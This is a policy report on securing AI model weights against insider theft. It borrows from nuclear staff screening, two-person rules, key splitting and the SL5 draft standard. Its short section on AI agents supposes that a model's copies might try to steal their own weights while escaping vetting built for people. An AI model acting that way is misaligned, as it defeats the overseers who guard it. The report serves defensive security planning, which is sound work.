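Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models. Guarding the weights is pointless after release. Before release, or when a company decides to keep a model private, it faces the same security problem as a closed lab.

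### The SL5 draft

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further than any of these frameworks. Thiergart and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, lead the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025. A year later about 100 people were working on its technical side, including security engineers from the leading labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Being thanked doesn't imply that they endorse everything in the draft.

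The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lab can't put up a shielded building or get a new security feature into a chip in six months, so version 0.1, published in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

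The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network may link several sites, but only through encrypted lines that pass through two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals, happens in weight enclaves inside this network. The enclaves run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Experiments that AI models carry out for research run elsewhere on the network, without direct access to the weights. Nuclear sites have a similar layout, with a vault inside a guarded area, and most staff never need to enter the vault.

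Each enclave has to fit within one physical facility. A physical cap limits how much data can leave it, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This would seriously constrain companies that train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be impossible under their rule, but raise the possibility of carrying drives between sites once a day.

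The draft also depends on chip features that don't fully exist yet. Data should reach the AI chip encrypted, and only the chip should decrypt it, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer or taps a cable can't read it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips meet part of this requirement, but they rely on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and the manufacturers' security promises don't cover physical attacks on the hardware. The buildings would follow US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold secret information, with shielding against stray radio signals and entrances designed to stop one person from following another through. Staff would fall into five tiers by level of access, and critical operations on the most protected models would need dual authorization.

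All of this is a non-binding proposal that Thiergart and colleagues expect to change substantially. They aren't sure that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or that any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a determined state, even with two encryption devices.

The isolated network serves development, training and internal use, but a lab also has to answer millions of customers over the internet, and it can't do that from a network with no outside connection. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a lab could keep serving a model at all under SL5. Anthropic serves its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the enclaves would fit best around models it hasn't released, which may well be the most valuable ones to steal. Once the company sells access to a model, it needs another way to protect the copies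 that serve customers.

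## Can nuclear staff screening be copied?

An AI company could copy part of the nuclear approach to staff without anyone's permission, by cutting the number of jobs that need screening, reviewing the people in them every year and telling them to report worrying behaviour. The rest is harder to copy, because it depends on government files that no company can open or on medical questions that American law stops most employers from asking.

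### How the Human Reliability Program works

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program*, Part 712 of the federal energy regulations, covers four groups of jobs. The first involves having access to Category I special nuclear material, or guarding or transporting it. "Access" includes being close enough to steal or tamper with the material despite the site's other controls, so a maintenance worker could need certification without ever handling plutonium. The second group works with nuclear explosives, and the third learns the weak points in the protection of shipments. The fourth covers other work in which one person could gravely damage national security, and a senior official has to approve each addition to it. A site might use this fourth group for the people who look after model weights.

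The most useful part of the rule for an AI company may be 712.10(c), a paragraph on avoiding certification. Before managers nominate a job for the catch-all group, they must analyse the risk it poses. If tighter physical, administrative or other controls would make certification unnecessary, the site must adopt those controls instead where practicable.

The same order of work would suit model weights. Suppose 300 researchers can read a model's weights because that is the easiest way to run experiments. If most of them only need to send the model inputs and study its outputs, the company can build a service for that and withdraw their permission to read the file. It might then have 30 people to screen. Anthropic's cut in standing access follows this logic. So do the calls for tighter limits on staff access reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta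 and Croxton, 2026) after the arrest at OpenAI.

Everyone in the programme needs a Q clearance, the department's highest, which is roughly equivalent to Top Secret at other agencies and requires a government background investigation. Candidates also sign medical and other releases, take a course, and pass drug and alcohol tests. They can't have used a hallucinogen in the previous five years. For some positions, they must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie-detector test.

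Certification lasts at most twelve months, and renewing it takes four reviews:

- The supervisor assesses the person from personal knowledge, looking for any of 13 kinds of concern. These range from arrests and threats of violence to recurring money trouble and the appearance of unusual stress.
- A doctor and a psychologist assess the person's health against a written analysis of the job, without which they may not start. The psychologist interviews everyone yearly and gives a formal psychological test at the outset and every third year.
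- A management official reads both reports together with the results of the drug and alcohol tests.
- A security specialist goes through the person's security file. Keeping the Q clearance doesn't guarantee certification, because officials can weigh the same concern again under the stricter standard.

Everyone takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every twelve months, and further tests after an accident or other reportable event. People have two hours to report for a test. Anyone who refuses a drug test is immediately removed from sensitive duties. A breath-alcohol reading of 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual American driving limit, is enough to send someone home for at least 24 hours. Two managers must agree before anyone is tested on suspicion, and at least one of them must be in the person's chain of supervision or on the medical staff.

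Between reviews, the department relies on people to report on themselves and each other. They must tell the medical staff immediately about any condition that needs medication or treatment, and report any behaviour in a certified colleague that might make that person unreliable. After five days of sick leave, they must see the doctor or psychologist in person before returning to normal duties.

Any doubt about a person counts against them. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off the work at once, bar them from the material areas even with an escort, and notify the management official within 24 hours. This temporary removal isn't a finding that the person is unfit, and it isn't in itself a reason to stop pay or benefits. If the senior federal manager at the site then revokes the certification, the person has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration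 or for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing they can bring a lawyer and call witnesses, but they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it. The judge ignores any evidence that they have since reformed. Either side can appeal to an under secretary of the department.

These procedures make sense together, although they look harsh. A supervisor is probably more willing to act on a vague worry if the colleague keeps their salary. An easier way to remove people might have helped in Nidal Hasan's case. An AI company could copy this arrangement by moving people, on full pay, to work without access to the weights while it investigates the concern.

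### Screening by the military and by power companies

The military's Personnel Reliability Program is based on similar ideas. A commander or another certifying official approves people for nuclear duties, continues to monitor them and can suspend them immediately. The official also has easy access to medical information, since service members mostly see military doctors.

The NRC leaves much of the work to the companies it licenses. Before a power company lets anyone walk around a reactor site unescorted, it has to check their background, including a criminal record search through the FBI, and have a psychologist assess them. Co-workers and supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. Separate fitness-for-duty rules cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue, and limit the hours that people in important jobs can work. Every year the company runs random drug and alcohol tests equal in number to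 half its covered workforce, so many employees are not tested in a given year.

Of the three regimes, the NRC's comes closest to what an AI company would need, because private employers do the screening. But a federal rule requires those employers to screen people and gives them legal protection that an AI company lacks.

### What the programmes catch

Nuclear companies reported that 1,174 workers failed a drug or alcohol test in 2025, the most in five years, and that a record 293 tried to cheat (Moltzen, 2026, *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*). These counts don't give the failure rate, and an increase could come from more testing or more drug use. The counts do show that the tests find people whom background checks did not keep out.

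One of them was a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. He gave a sample for a random drug test on 17 July 2025 and worked at the reactor two days later. On 28 July, the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal cutoff. Two months later, he failed another test, which he took to regain access to the plant. The random test detected his drug use when no supervisor had noticed a reason to test him, but the result took eleven days.

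None of these results concerns theft. Drug tests matter at a reactor because an impaired operator can cause an accident. Drug use might also expose someone to blackmail, but a spy who is sober, solvent and mentally healthy would pass every test. The number of removals is also hard to interpret. A high number could mean that a programme catches dangerous people or punishes harmless ones, and a low number could mean that the staff are reliable or that nobody is checking. Part 712 requires each site's medical director to send the department an annual summary of medical activity, but it doesn't require anyone to publish removals.

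Nuclear staff don't always report their colleagues, even when the rules require it. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that officers who launch nuclear missiles from Malmstrom base in Montana had been cheating on their proficiency tests. It suspended 34 officers, some for cheating and others because they had apparently known about it and kept quiet. Launch officers must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which requires them to report concerns about colleagues, yet the Air Force discovered the cheating only by chance, during a drug investigation. The colleagues who heard Sharif Mobley talk about holy war also had a duty to report him. People seem to keep quiet about friends whether or not a rule tells them to speak, so an AI company that copied only the rule shouldn't expect much from it.

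### Most people a screen flags will be honest

Even a good screening test works poorly when malicious insiders are rare. Suppose a company screens 2,000 employees, two of whom intend to steal the weights, and the test flags 80 percent of malicious insiders and 5 percent of honest staff. Both rates are assumptions, because nobody has seen enough malicious insiders to measure the real ones, and an interview and a background check would probably do worse.

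The screen flags 0.05 × 1,998, or about 100 honest people. It flags 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 insiders on average. In general,

chance that a flagged person is an insider = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where *s* is the share of insiders the screen flags, *f* the share of honest people it flags, and *b* the share of insiders among the staff. With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.001, the answer is 1.6 percent. About one flagged person in 63 is an insider. There is also a 36 percent chance that the screen misses at least one of the two.

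A company that fired everyone it flagged would lose a hundred honest employees to get rid of one or two thieves. The Human Reliability Program partly avoids this by removing flagged staff temporarily while it looks more closely. A second, equally accurate screen whose mistakes were independent of the first's would cut the number of honest employees flagged from a hundred to five, while still catching 1.3 thieves on average. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has learned to get through one interview will probably get through the next, as Aldrich Ames did with the CIA's lie detector tests.

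Repeating the screening every year increases the number of honest staff who are falsely flagged. If an honest person has a 5 percent chance of a false flag each year, and the years are independent, 23 percent of honest staff will have at least one within five years. In practice, the same anxious or indebted people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer honest staff would be affected, but the effect on those people would be much worse.

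Screening becomes more manageable when fewer people need it, as the table shows. It keeps the share of insiders at one in a thousand.

| People screened | Insiders present, on average | Insiders flagged, on average | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2 or 3 |

The odds that a flagged person is an insider are the same in every row. However, a company can properly investigate two or three people but not a hundred, which is the practical argument for borrowing 712.10(c) first. A spy would try to join the small group, though, so the share of insiders could be higher there than in the whole company. A flagged person would then be more likely to be an insider, and each miss would do more harm.

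The arithmetic also leaves out deterrence. Some people who would fail a screen never apply for the job, and some who might be tempted later know that they are being watched. No one knows how many people this deters.

### The nuclear rules loosened in 2026, or nearly did

In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a security rule that would halve the random testing rate for most employees of licensed companies, from 50 to 25 percent a year. The rate would stay at 50 percent for contractors, licensed operators, security staff and some supervisors. Moltzen reports that the change would eliminate about 12,600 tests a year, which implies that it would affect roughly 50,000 employees. If a site never picks anyone twice in one year, an employee's chance of going two years without a random test would rise from 25 to 56 percent. Refresher training would come every two years instead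 of every year, and companies would no longer audit the laboratories, which federal inspectors already visit twice a year.

The agency cites 35 years of low positive rates among these employees. New York State replied that the agency had offered no substantive analysis to support the cut, and the main electrical workers' union also objected. The Watts Bar case doesn't settle the dispute, because licensed operators would keep the higher testing rate. The change was still a proposal in mid-September.

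Part 712, the regulation behind the Human Reliability Program, nearly acquired an expiry date in 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which many of its regulations would lapse automatically unless the energy secretary renewed them. Most would have had one year, but Part 712 would have had five because it helps protect the department's staff, materials and information. Several states objected in a letter included in California Attorney General filings, and other commenters warned that regulations could lapse even if the department never held the public consultation it had promised. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The same provisions remain in the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*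 (2026), a proposal issued on the same day as the rule and still pending in July.

The NRC wants to spend less on testing people who rarely fail, and the Department of Energy wants regular reviews of all its rules. Neither agency argued that screening doesn't work. But because the rules may change, an AI company that promises to meet "nuclear standards" should say which year's standards it means.

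### The SL5 draft's private clearance system

The SL5 draft contains the most developed attempt to adapt clearances for AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues call it the strongest feasible private version of a government programme. The company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the position has to the protected models and the systems that secure them. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary office access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The company reviews these assignments each year.

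Everyone fills in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The real SF-86 is the questionnaire on which applicants for a US government clearance list their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The private one asks for similar information, but the company can check it only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens at higher levels to 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring triggers a new check sooner.

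Obligations and monitoring also increase with the level. At SenL-3 people must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, at SenL-4 they must give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 the restrictions continue after they leave the company. The lower levels have periodic criminal record checks and account audits, while the custodians' work on the systems that hold the weights is intensively monitored.

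Even the custodians would go 13 months between full screenings, slightly longer than the twelve-month limit in the Human Reliability Program. The kind of review matters more than the interval. Annual certification at a weapons plant includes reviews by a supervisor, a doctor and a psychologist, and a check of the person's government file. The SL5 controls published so far rely mainly on disclosure, interviews and computer monitoring. This could be a reasonable trade for model weights, because a custodian has to use a computer to steal a file, whereas a drunk or suicidal technician beside a nuclear explosive is dangerous without stealing anything.

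The draft also lets companies give people provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate. Companies that hire quickly will be tempted to use this option often. The Department of Energy makes new candidates wait for certification before they start the work, although people already in a job when the department designates it may finish most of the requirements afterwards.

### What American employment law allows

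Much of the medical screening used for nuclear staff wouldn't carry over to an ordinary employer. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a company can require a medical examination after making a job offer if it examines everyone it hires for that kind of work. Once employees have started, it can ask them medical questions only if these are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Tests for illegal drugs don't count as medical examinations under the act, but alcohol tests generally do. A yearly psychological interview might meet the business-necessity standard for 30 people with custody of model weights, but it almost certainly wouldn't for 2,000 engineers.

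An employer can defend a medical inquiry by showing that another federal rule requires it. Part 712 gives contractors at weapons plants that defense, but AI companies have no comparable rule. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, with an exception for the government's own tests of contractors in nuclear weapons work. The ban may not be much of a loss for AI companies, since Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

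State law adds more obstacles, and most leading labs are based in California. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, telling senators that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy could learn from the report what investigators knew and how they found out. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in California, or in Illinois, which restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans.

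The article in Just Security suggests that Congress override these state procedures only for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. That would solve Lyons's problem but do some harm to honest people. If the base-rate example is anywhere near right, almost everyone with an unfavourable report is innocent, and a copy of the report is their best chance of correcting a mistake. The Department of Energy can also withhold parts of its evidence, but it gives people a hearing. A law that let AI companies keep their reports secret should provide something similar.

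In the meantime, a company may avoid some of these duties by using its own investigators. Labs have begun to recruit people with the right background, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers know what to look for, but they can't bring their former agency's files with them.

### Foreign-born researchers

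Requiring a Q clearance would exclude a large part of AI companies' staff, because the government normally clears only US citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In another count, 38 percent of researchers who published at the leading AI conferences had done their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Many of these people have since become US citizens, and some of those in the 70 percent are Americans who studied abroad, so the ineligible share is smaller than these figures. Even so, a citizens-only rule for everyone near a frontier model would push talented people towards competitors, including China, which actively recruits them.

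Foreign birth is also a very poor screen. If 70 percent of the 2,000 employees in the example were foreign-born or foreign-educated, treating them all as suspects would flag 1,400 people, at least 1,398 of them honest. Federal law forbids employers to reject people for their national origin, and largely forbids them to prefer citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

The US government imposed a blunter restriction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the order on 30 June. The order covered use of the models, not their weights, but labs now have to plan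 for the possibility that a government letter will bar many of their researchers from their work overnight.

Export law offers a better model. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and defence and chip companies have worked under this rule for decades. Under one provision of the arms export rules, nationality alone doesn't bar someone. The employer can look instead for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing business ties or dealings with their agents. Just Security recommends scaling this test to a person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists. People who work with unreleased models would be asked about their contacts, and the few who can move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny.

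Screening staff for foreign contacts is fairer than screening them by birthplace, and it would probably catch more insider threats. It would still burden immigrants with parents abroad more than people whose families live in the US, because they have more contacts to explain. Some legal barriers would also remain. Companies can share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but these exceptions don't cover Chinese nationals, and under the arms rules the government's policy is to refuse licences for them. Companies might therefore have to keep Chinese nationals off certain work, such as tests that try to get weapons information out of a model.

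### Government help with vetting

A private investigator can find debts, lawsuits and criminal convictions. But no commercial database shows whether an intelligence agency has seen someone meet a foreign intelligence officer, which is what a company most needs to know about a recruited spy. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting is enough for SL5, and suggest that companies might need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information, or new legal authority. They also ask for two-person approval of work on the weights, partly because they expect private vetting to miss capable adversaries.

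The US government may help AI companies vet their staff. A national security memorandum from June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* lists help with personnel vetting among the tasks, alongside shared threat intelligence and joint security tests. Power companies already receive FBI criminal records on the people they let into reactors, which is a precedent for giving private employers such help. However, criminal records are much less sensitive than counterintelligence files.

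Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about a person's access. This would protect sources and avoid the California disclosure problem. But an employee who lost access because of a secret recommendation would have no one to appeal to, whereas a technician at a weapons plant can go before a judge. Relying on federal recommendations for hiring would also give the government leverage over the lab, which the June episode suggests officials might use. Limiting the scheme to the few dozen people who can copy weights would reduce both problems, and the government's files matter most for those people.

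The other limit is whether staff will accept the screening. A company can require yearly interviews and travel notices from its custodians, as Los Alamos does. But a researcher who dislikes this can move to a competitor that doesn't require it, while technicians who handle plutonium have far fewer other employers to choose from. A company can offer custodians more pay, or make the job an administrative one that ambitious researchers don't need. The second option seems better, because it costs less and leaves fewer researchers with access to the weights.

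### AI agents

None of these screening measures covers AI agents, which already do much of the work inside the labs. The nuclear reviews are designed for people, who have medical histories, bank accounts and colleagues who notice when something is wrong. Thiergart and colleagues assign their sensitivity levels to human positions, so an agent running under a custodian's account could have the custodian's access without being vetted itself.

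Testing a model before deployment is roughly equivalent to screening before hiring, but the statistics are different. The base-rate example depends on 2,000 employees each having their own motives. Copies of one model share the same weights, so if one copy would try to steal them under certain conditions, the others probably would too. A company whose tests missed the problem would have missed it in every copy.

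## What does the two-person rule stop, and can it protect weights?

The two-person rule stops a thief who acts alone, as long as the second person is honest, alert and able to recognise a wrong act. A second technician in a plutonium vault is reasonably likely to meet those conditions, more so than an engineer who clicks "approve" on a laptop. For model weights, the rule therefore suits a short list of rare acts, and it gives little protection if one administrator can switch it off.

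### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

The two-person rule is best known from the two officers who turn launch keys at the same moment. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories, describes its use to protect gold nearly a century before nuclear weapons existed. In 1855 a British railway sent gold towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the two keys in different towns so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves stole part of the gold anyway. An employee gave them a wax impression of one key, and they copied the other, which was kept in an unlocked cupboard. By 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association was recommending that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault. Its main concern was the bank's legal liability when a customer claimed a loss.

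Pedersen found no record of the military using the rule before June 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum on locks for the nuclear weapons that NATO allies operated. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed the dangers the locks should guard against and put "actions by an individual psychotic" first. Some of the locks relied on split knowledge, in which two men each set half of the code and neither learned the whole. Missile submarines still had no such locks in 1987, because a launch already needed so many of the crew. Everyone aboard heard that launch orders had arrived, two teams of officers that did not include the captain verified them, and crew members with no part in the launch held the keys until then.

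By 1979, a report for the Naval Surface Weapons Center listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material itself. It is unclear how the rule spread from banks to nuclear weapons. Pedersen suspects that other industries copied the banks, but found no documents from the years between 1914 and 1962.

### What the second person has to be able to do

In a US Air Force no-lone zone, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Both people present must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, be assigned to the task, understand it, and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act quickly. Pedersen did not find this last condition in the 1979 report. The Department of Energy sets similar conditions for work on nuclear explosives. The two people must also be able to see each other. A 1987 Marine Corps report on chemical shells, for example, called for them to be "within observation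 range of each other".

Airlines have argued about the same conditions. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps. After the crash, Canada and the United States both required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a cabin attendant may have to stand in when a pilot leaves. Many European pilots objected that the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates", and in late 2016 the European regulator proposed to let each airline decide. The pilots had a point, because an attendant can open the door for a locked-out captain but may not recognise a fatal change of course in time, and the rule gives one more person access to the controls.

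Weights allow a better arrangement, because the person who approves a copy doesn't need to be able to read the file. A company can have two people approve every export without increasing the number of people who could steal the weights alone.

On 5 August the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight security orders, including the one on material accounting, with plans that each site writes and a federal official approves. An approved plan binds the site as an order would. Material vaults at different sites may now differ more in how they apply rules like the two-person rule. The orders on nuclear explosives were not among the eight.

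### What gets past two people

Robbers can force both people to cooperate, as they did at Northern Bank in Belfast. At a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow airport in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider told robbers which guards they were, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over them and left with three tons of gold. Some credit unions reduce this risk when they open in the morning by having one employee check the building while another watches from outside, ready to call the police if the first doesn't come out on time. Nobody can open the vault until the watcher goes in. Two approvers of a weight export could similarly work in different cities, although an attacker with enough resources could still reach both.

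It is harder to stop the second person from deferring to a senior colleague. In Pedersen's account of the 1999 EgyptAir crash, which killed more than 200 people, a pilot who had recently received a reprimand ordered a younger first officer out of the cockpit and then put the plane into a dive alone. Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault. If Pedersen's account is right, the second person was qualified but left because a senior colleague told him to. An engineer whose manager wants an export approved tonight is under the same pressure, so the second approver should report to a different manager.

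Two people who work together every day stop checking each other. The IAEA recommends switching partners to reduce this complacency. It also recommends a more formal handover of tools that involves more than one person.

### The NRC's test for a conspiracy

American accounting rules for nuclear material also address collusion between two insiders. Section 74.51 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material*, covers sites licensed to hold and use five formula kilograms or more, except reactors and a few other kinds of facility. Their accounting systems must have checks that would detect false records hiding a theft, whether the falsification is by a single employee "in any position", including the head of accounting, or by two employees together, one with accounting duties and the other with responsibility or control in both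 the accounting and the guarding systems.

The rule doesn't explain the choice of pair, but the reason is probably that a person with a role in both systems could let material out of the door and also alter a record. The partner could then make a second record agree with the first. The Department of Energy's security order *DOE 5632.2A* (1988) likewise noted a "strong interface" between the two systems where insiders were concerned. A system that passes this test would presumably also catch a clerk working with an ordinary guard, but it doesn't have to catch three people working together.

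A related rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, bars any member of the security staff from controlling more than one of the redundant parts of a protective system if that could let them defeat it. Otherwise, a technician who looked after both the main alarm and its backup could disable both.

An AI company could apply the same test by asking whether its records would reveal a theft by any one employee, including the head of security. It could also ask whether they would reveal a theft by an engineer who maintains the logs, working with someone who administers both the logs and the access system. Anthropic's published list of controls does not show whether its records would reveal either theft.

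### The arithmetic of finding an accomplice

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 50 custodians and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing or forced to help a thief. One custodian wants to steal the weights and needs a second approval. If the company assigns the partner at random, the chance that the partner is corrupt is 1 percent. If the thief can ask any of the 49 colleagues, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39 percent. The thief still has to find the accomplice, and an honest colleague could report the approach to security. But an intelligence service that had recruited both of them could introduce them, so 39 percent is the safer figure to plan for against a state.

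| Arrangement | Company assigns the partners at random | Thief chooses the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvers from 50 custodians | 1% | 39% |
| Two approvers from 10 custodians | 1% | 9% |
| Three approvers from 50 custodians | 0.01% | 9% |

If a thief can choose who approves a request, cutting the pool of approvers from 50 people to 10 helps as much as requiring a third approver, and it doesn't slow anyone down. Assigning approvers at random helps far more than either and takes almost no effort if software picks the name.

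Rotating pairs at random gives two people less time to become friends or careless together, but a thief with one accomplice among 49 colleagues can keep making requests until the two are paired. The chance of this happening within a year is 66 percent at one request a week and 8 percent at one request a quarter, so rotation works well only if requests are rare. The company also has to stop people from cancelling and resubmitting a request until they get the partner they want.

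All these figures assume that custodians become corrupt independently of each other, which often won't be true. At the Russian weapons plant in 1998, a group tried to steal uranium. People on one team share a manager, a pay cut and perhaps a grievance, and a recruiter who has won over one of them will probably ask about the others. If having one corrupt custodian raises the chance that a close teammate is corrupt from 1 percent to 10 percent, the chance that both are corrupt is ten times the figure in the table. Casinos have people from unrelated departments watch the money count, often a cashier and an official from the state gaming commission.

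A lab can copy that for some acts but not all. Someone in the legal department can judge whether a partner company should receive a copy of a model, but not whether to approve a change to the code that loads it. The only people able to judge that change may sit at neighbouring desks.

### Which acts on weights need two people

For weights, the equivalent of the two-person rule is dual authorization, where a command runs only after two people have approved it. Requiring this for every use of the weights would be unworkable, since training and serving a model involve reading them constantly. It should apply to actions that could create a usable copy outside the company's control, or make it easier to create one later.

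| Act | What one person could do with it | What the second person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting weights from an enclave | Take the file | Which file, where it is going, who wants it and why |
| Releasing a key or decrypting a copy | Turn a useless encrypted copy into a working model | Whether this machine should be running this model |
| Changing code inside the enclave | Add a routine that leaks the weights slowly | The code itself, not the author's summary of it |
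| Changing permissions | Give access to an accomplice or a fake account | Whether the person is real and needs the access |
| Changing the approval system, the logs or the outbound limit | Remove the obstacle first and steal later | Whether the change weakens a control, and for how long |

An approval also has to be specific. At a nuclear site, staff check every removal of material against a current schedule that lists the material, the quantity, the time and the people authorised to take it. An approval for weights should identify the exact file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Otherwise an approval to move an old test model could be used to move the newest one. The approval should also name the destination and expire within hours.

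### How computers enforce it

One method encrypts the weights and splits the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among any number of people so that a chosen number of them can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. To require two people, the system treats the key as a number, say 7, and picks a line that crosses the vertical axis there, such as y = 7 + 3x. Each of three custodians gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A custodian with only one point can draw a line through it to any number on the axis, so the point reveals nothing about the key. (Real systems use huge numbers and wrap-around arithmetic, which makes this strictly true.) Requiring three people takes a parabola instead of a line.

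ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system, protects a recovery key this way. The people who hold shares of the key come from around the world, and at least five of them must act together to rebuild it.

A key split between two custodians is vulnerable when they combine their shares. If they rebuild the key on a laptop, the laptop's owner can keep a copy and use it alone from then on. Custodians should therefore combine the shares only inside tamper-resistant hardware that uses the key without revealing it.

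The other method is an approval system. Software holds the key, or controls access to it, and acts only when it has two valid signatures on the same request. It can record who approved what and tie an approval to one file and one destination, which a split key can't. But whoever controls the software can forge the result. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method for SL5. Combining them is stronger, because the hardware then releases the key only for a request that two people have signed.

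Pedersen also describes a stricter design by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"). Two administrators each make the same change on separate copies of a machine, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to plant a back door, everyone built a different one, so the system caught them all. Two colluding administrators could still agree on a back door in advance. Doing everything twice would be tedious for ordinary work, and two honest programmers will rarely write identical code, but ISE-T could suit short, rare changes such as adding a custodian.

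### Who controls the approval system

The administrators of an approval system are its most dangerous insiders. Someone who can edit the list of approvers can add a second account of their own and use it to approve their own requests. Someone who can update the software can install a version without the rule. Changes to the system therefore also need two people, preferably from a different team than the custodians. No administrator should control the logs, for the same reason that the NRC doesn't let one guard control both an alarm and its backup. A lab that rents its servers has to consider the same risks from the cloud provider's staff.

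In 2008, a single administrator locked everyone else out of San Francisco's computer network for weeks, including out of payroll and police records. Terry Childs was the only person who had the passwords. He refused to hand them over even in jail, and eventually gave them to the mayor in person. The city had given him sole control although he had a conviction for aggravated burglary.

Two honest approvers can also miss a theft carried out in harmless-looking steps. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are each authorised. They suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only bundles of operations that the company has verified as a whole. They also want the physical cap on outbound data to hold even if every approval fails.

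### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which commands need dual authorization, with an emphasis on protected models and their keys. At least one custodian from the top staff tier must take part in every weight operation. Engineers can't open an interactive coding session in a weight enclave, so much of the checking happens before signed code goes in, when a reviewer has time to read it.

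The draft also borrows the physical rule, requiring two authorised people to be present at all times in the shielded areas, which it calls Red Zones. Anyone who isn't a top-tier custodian, including staff one tier below, must have a custodian beside them throughout, and the company logs what they do.

This is close to a no-lone zone, but it may not fit a research lab. The draft puts every terminal on the isolated network inside a Red Zone. Read literally, it requires a researcher who only wants to run an experiment there, far from the weights, to be a custodian or sit with one. A company with 300 such researchers would need many escorts or would have to make most of the researchers custodians, even though the aim is to keep the number of custodians small. A later version could keep the strict rule for the weight enclaves and relax it for ordinary terminals.

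### Habit, delay and emergencies

A person who approves 40 requests a day will soon approve them without reading. This is probably a bigger hole than collusion. If a partner is corrupt with probability *c*, and an honest partner catches a bad request with probability *d*, then

chance that a bad request succeeds = c + (1 − c)(1 − d)

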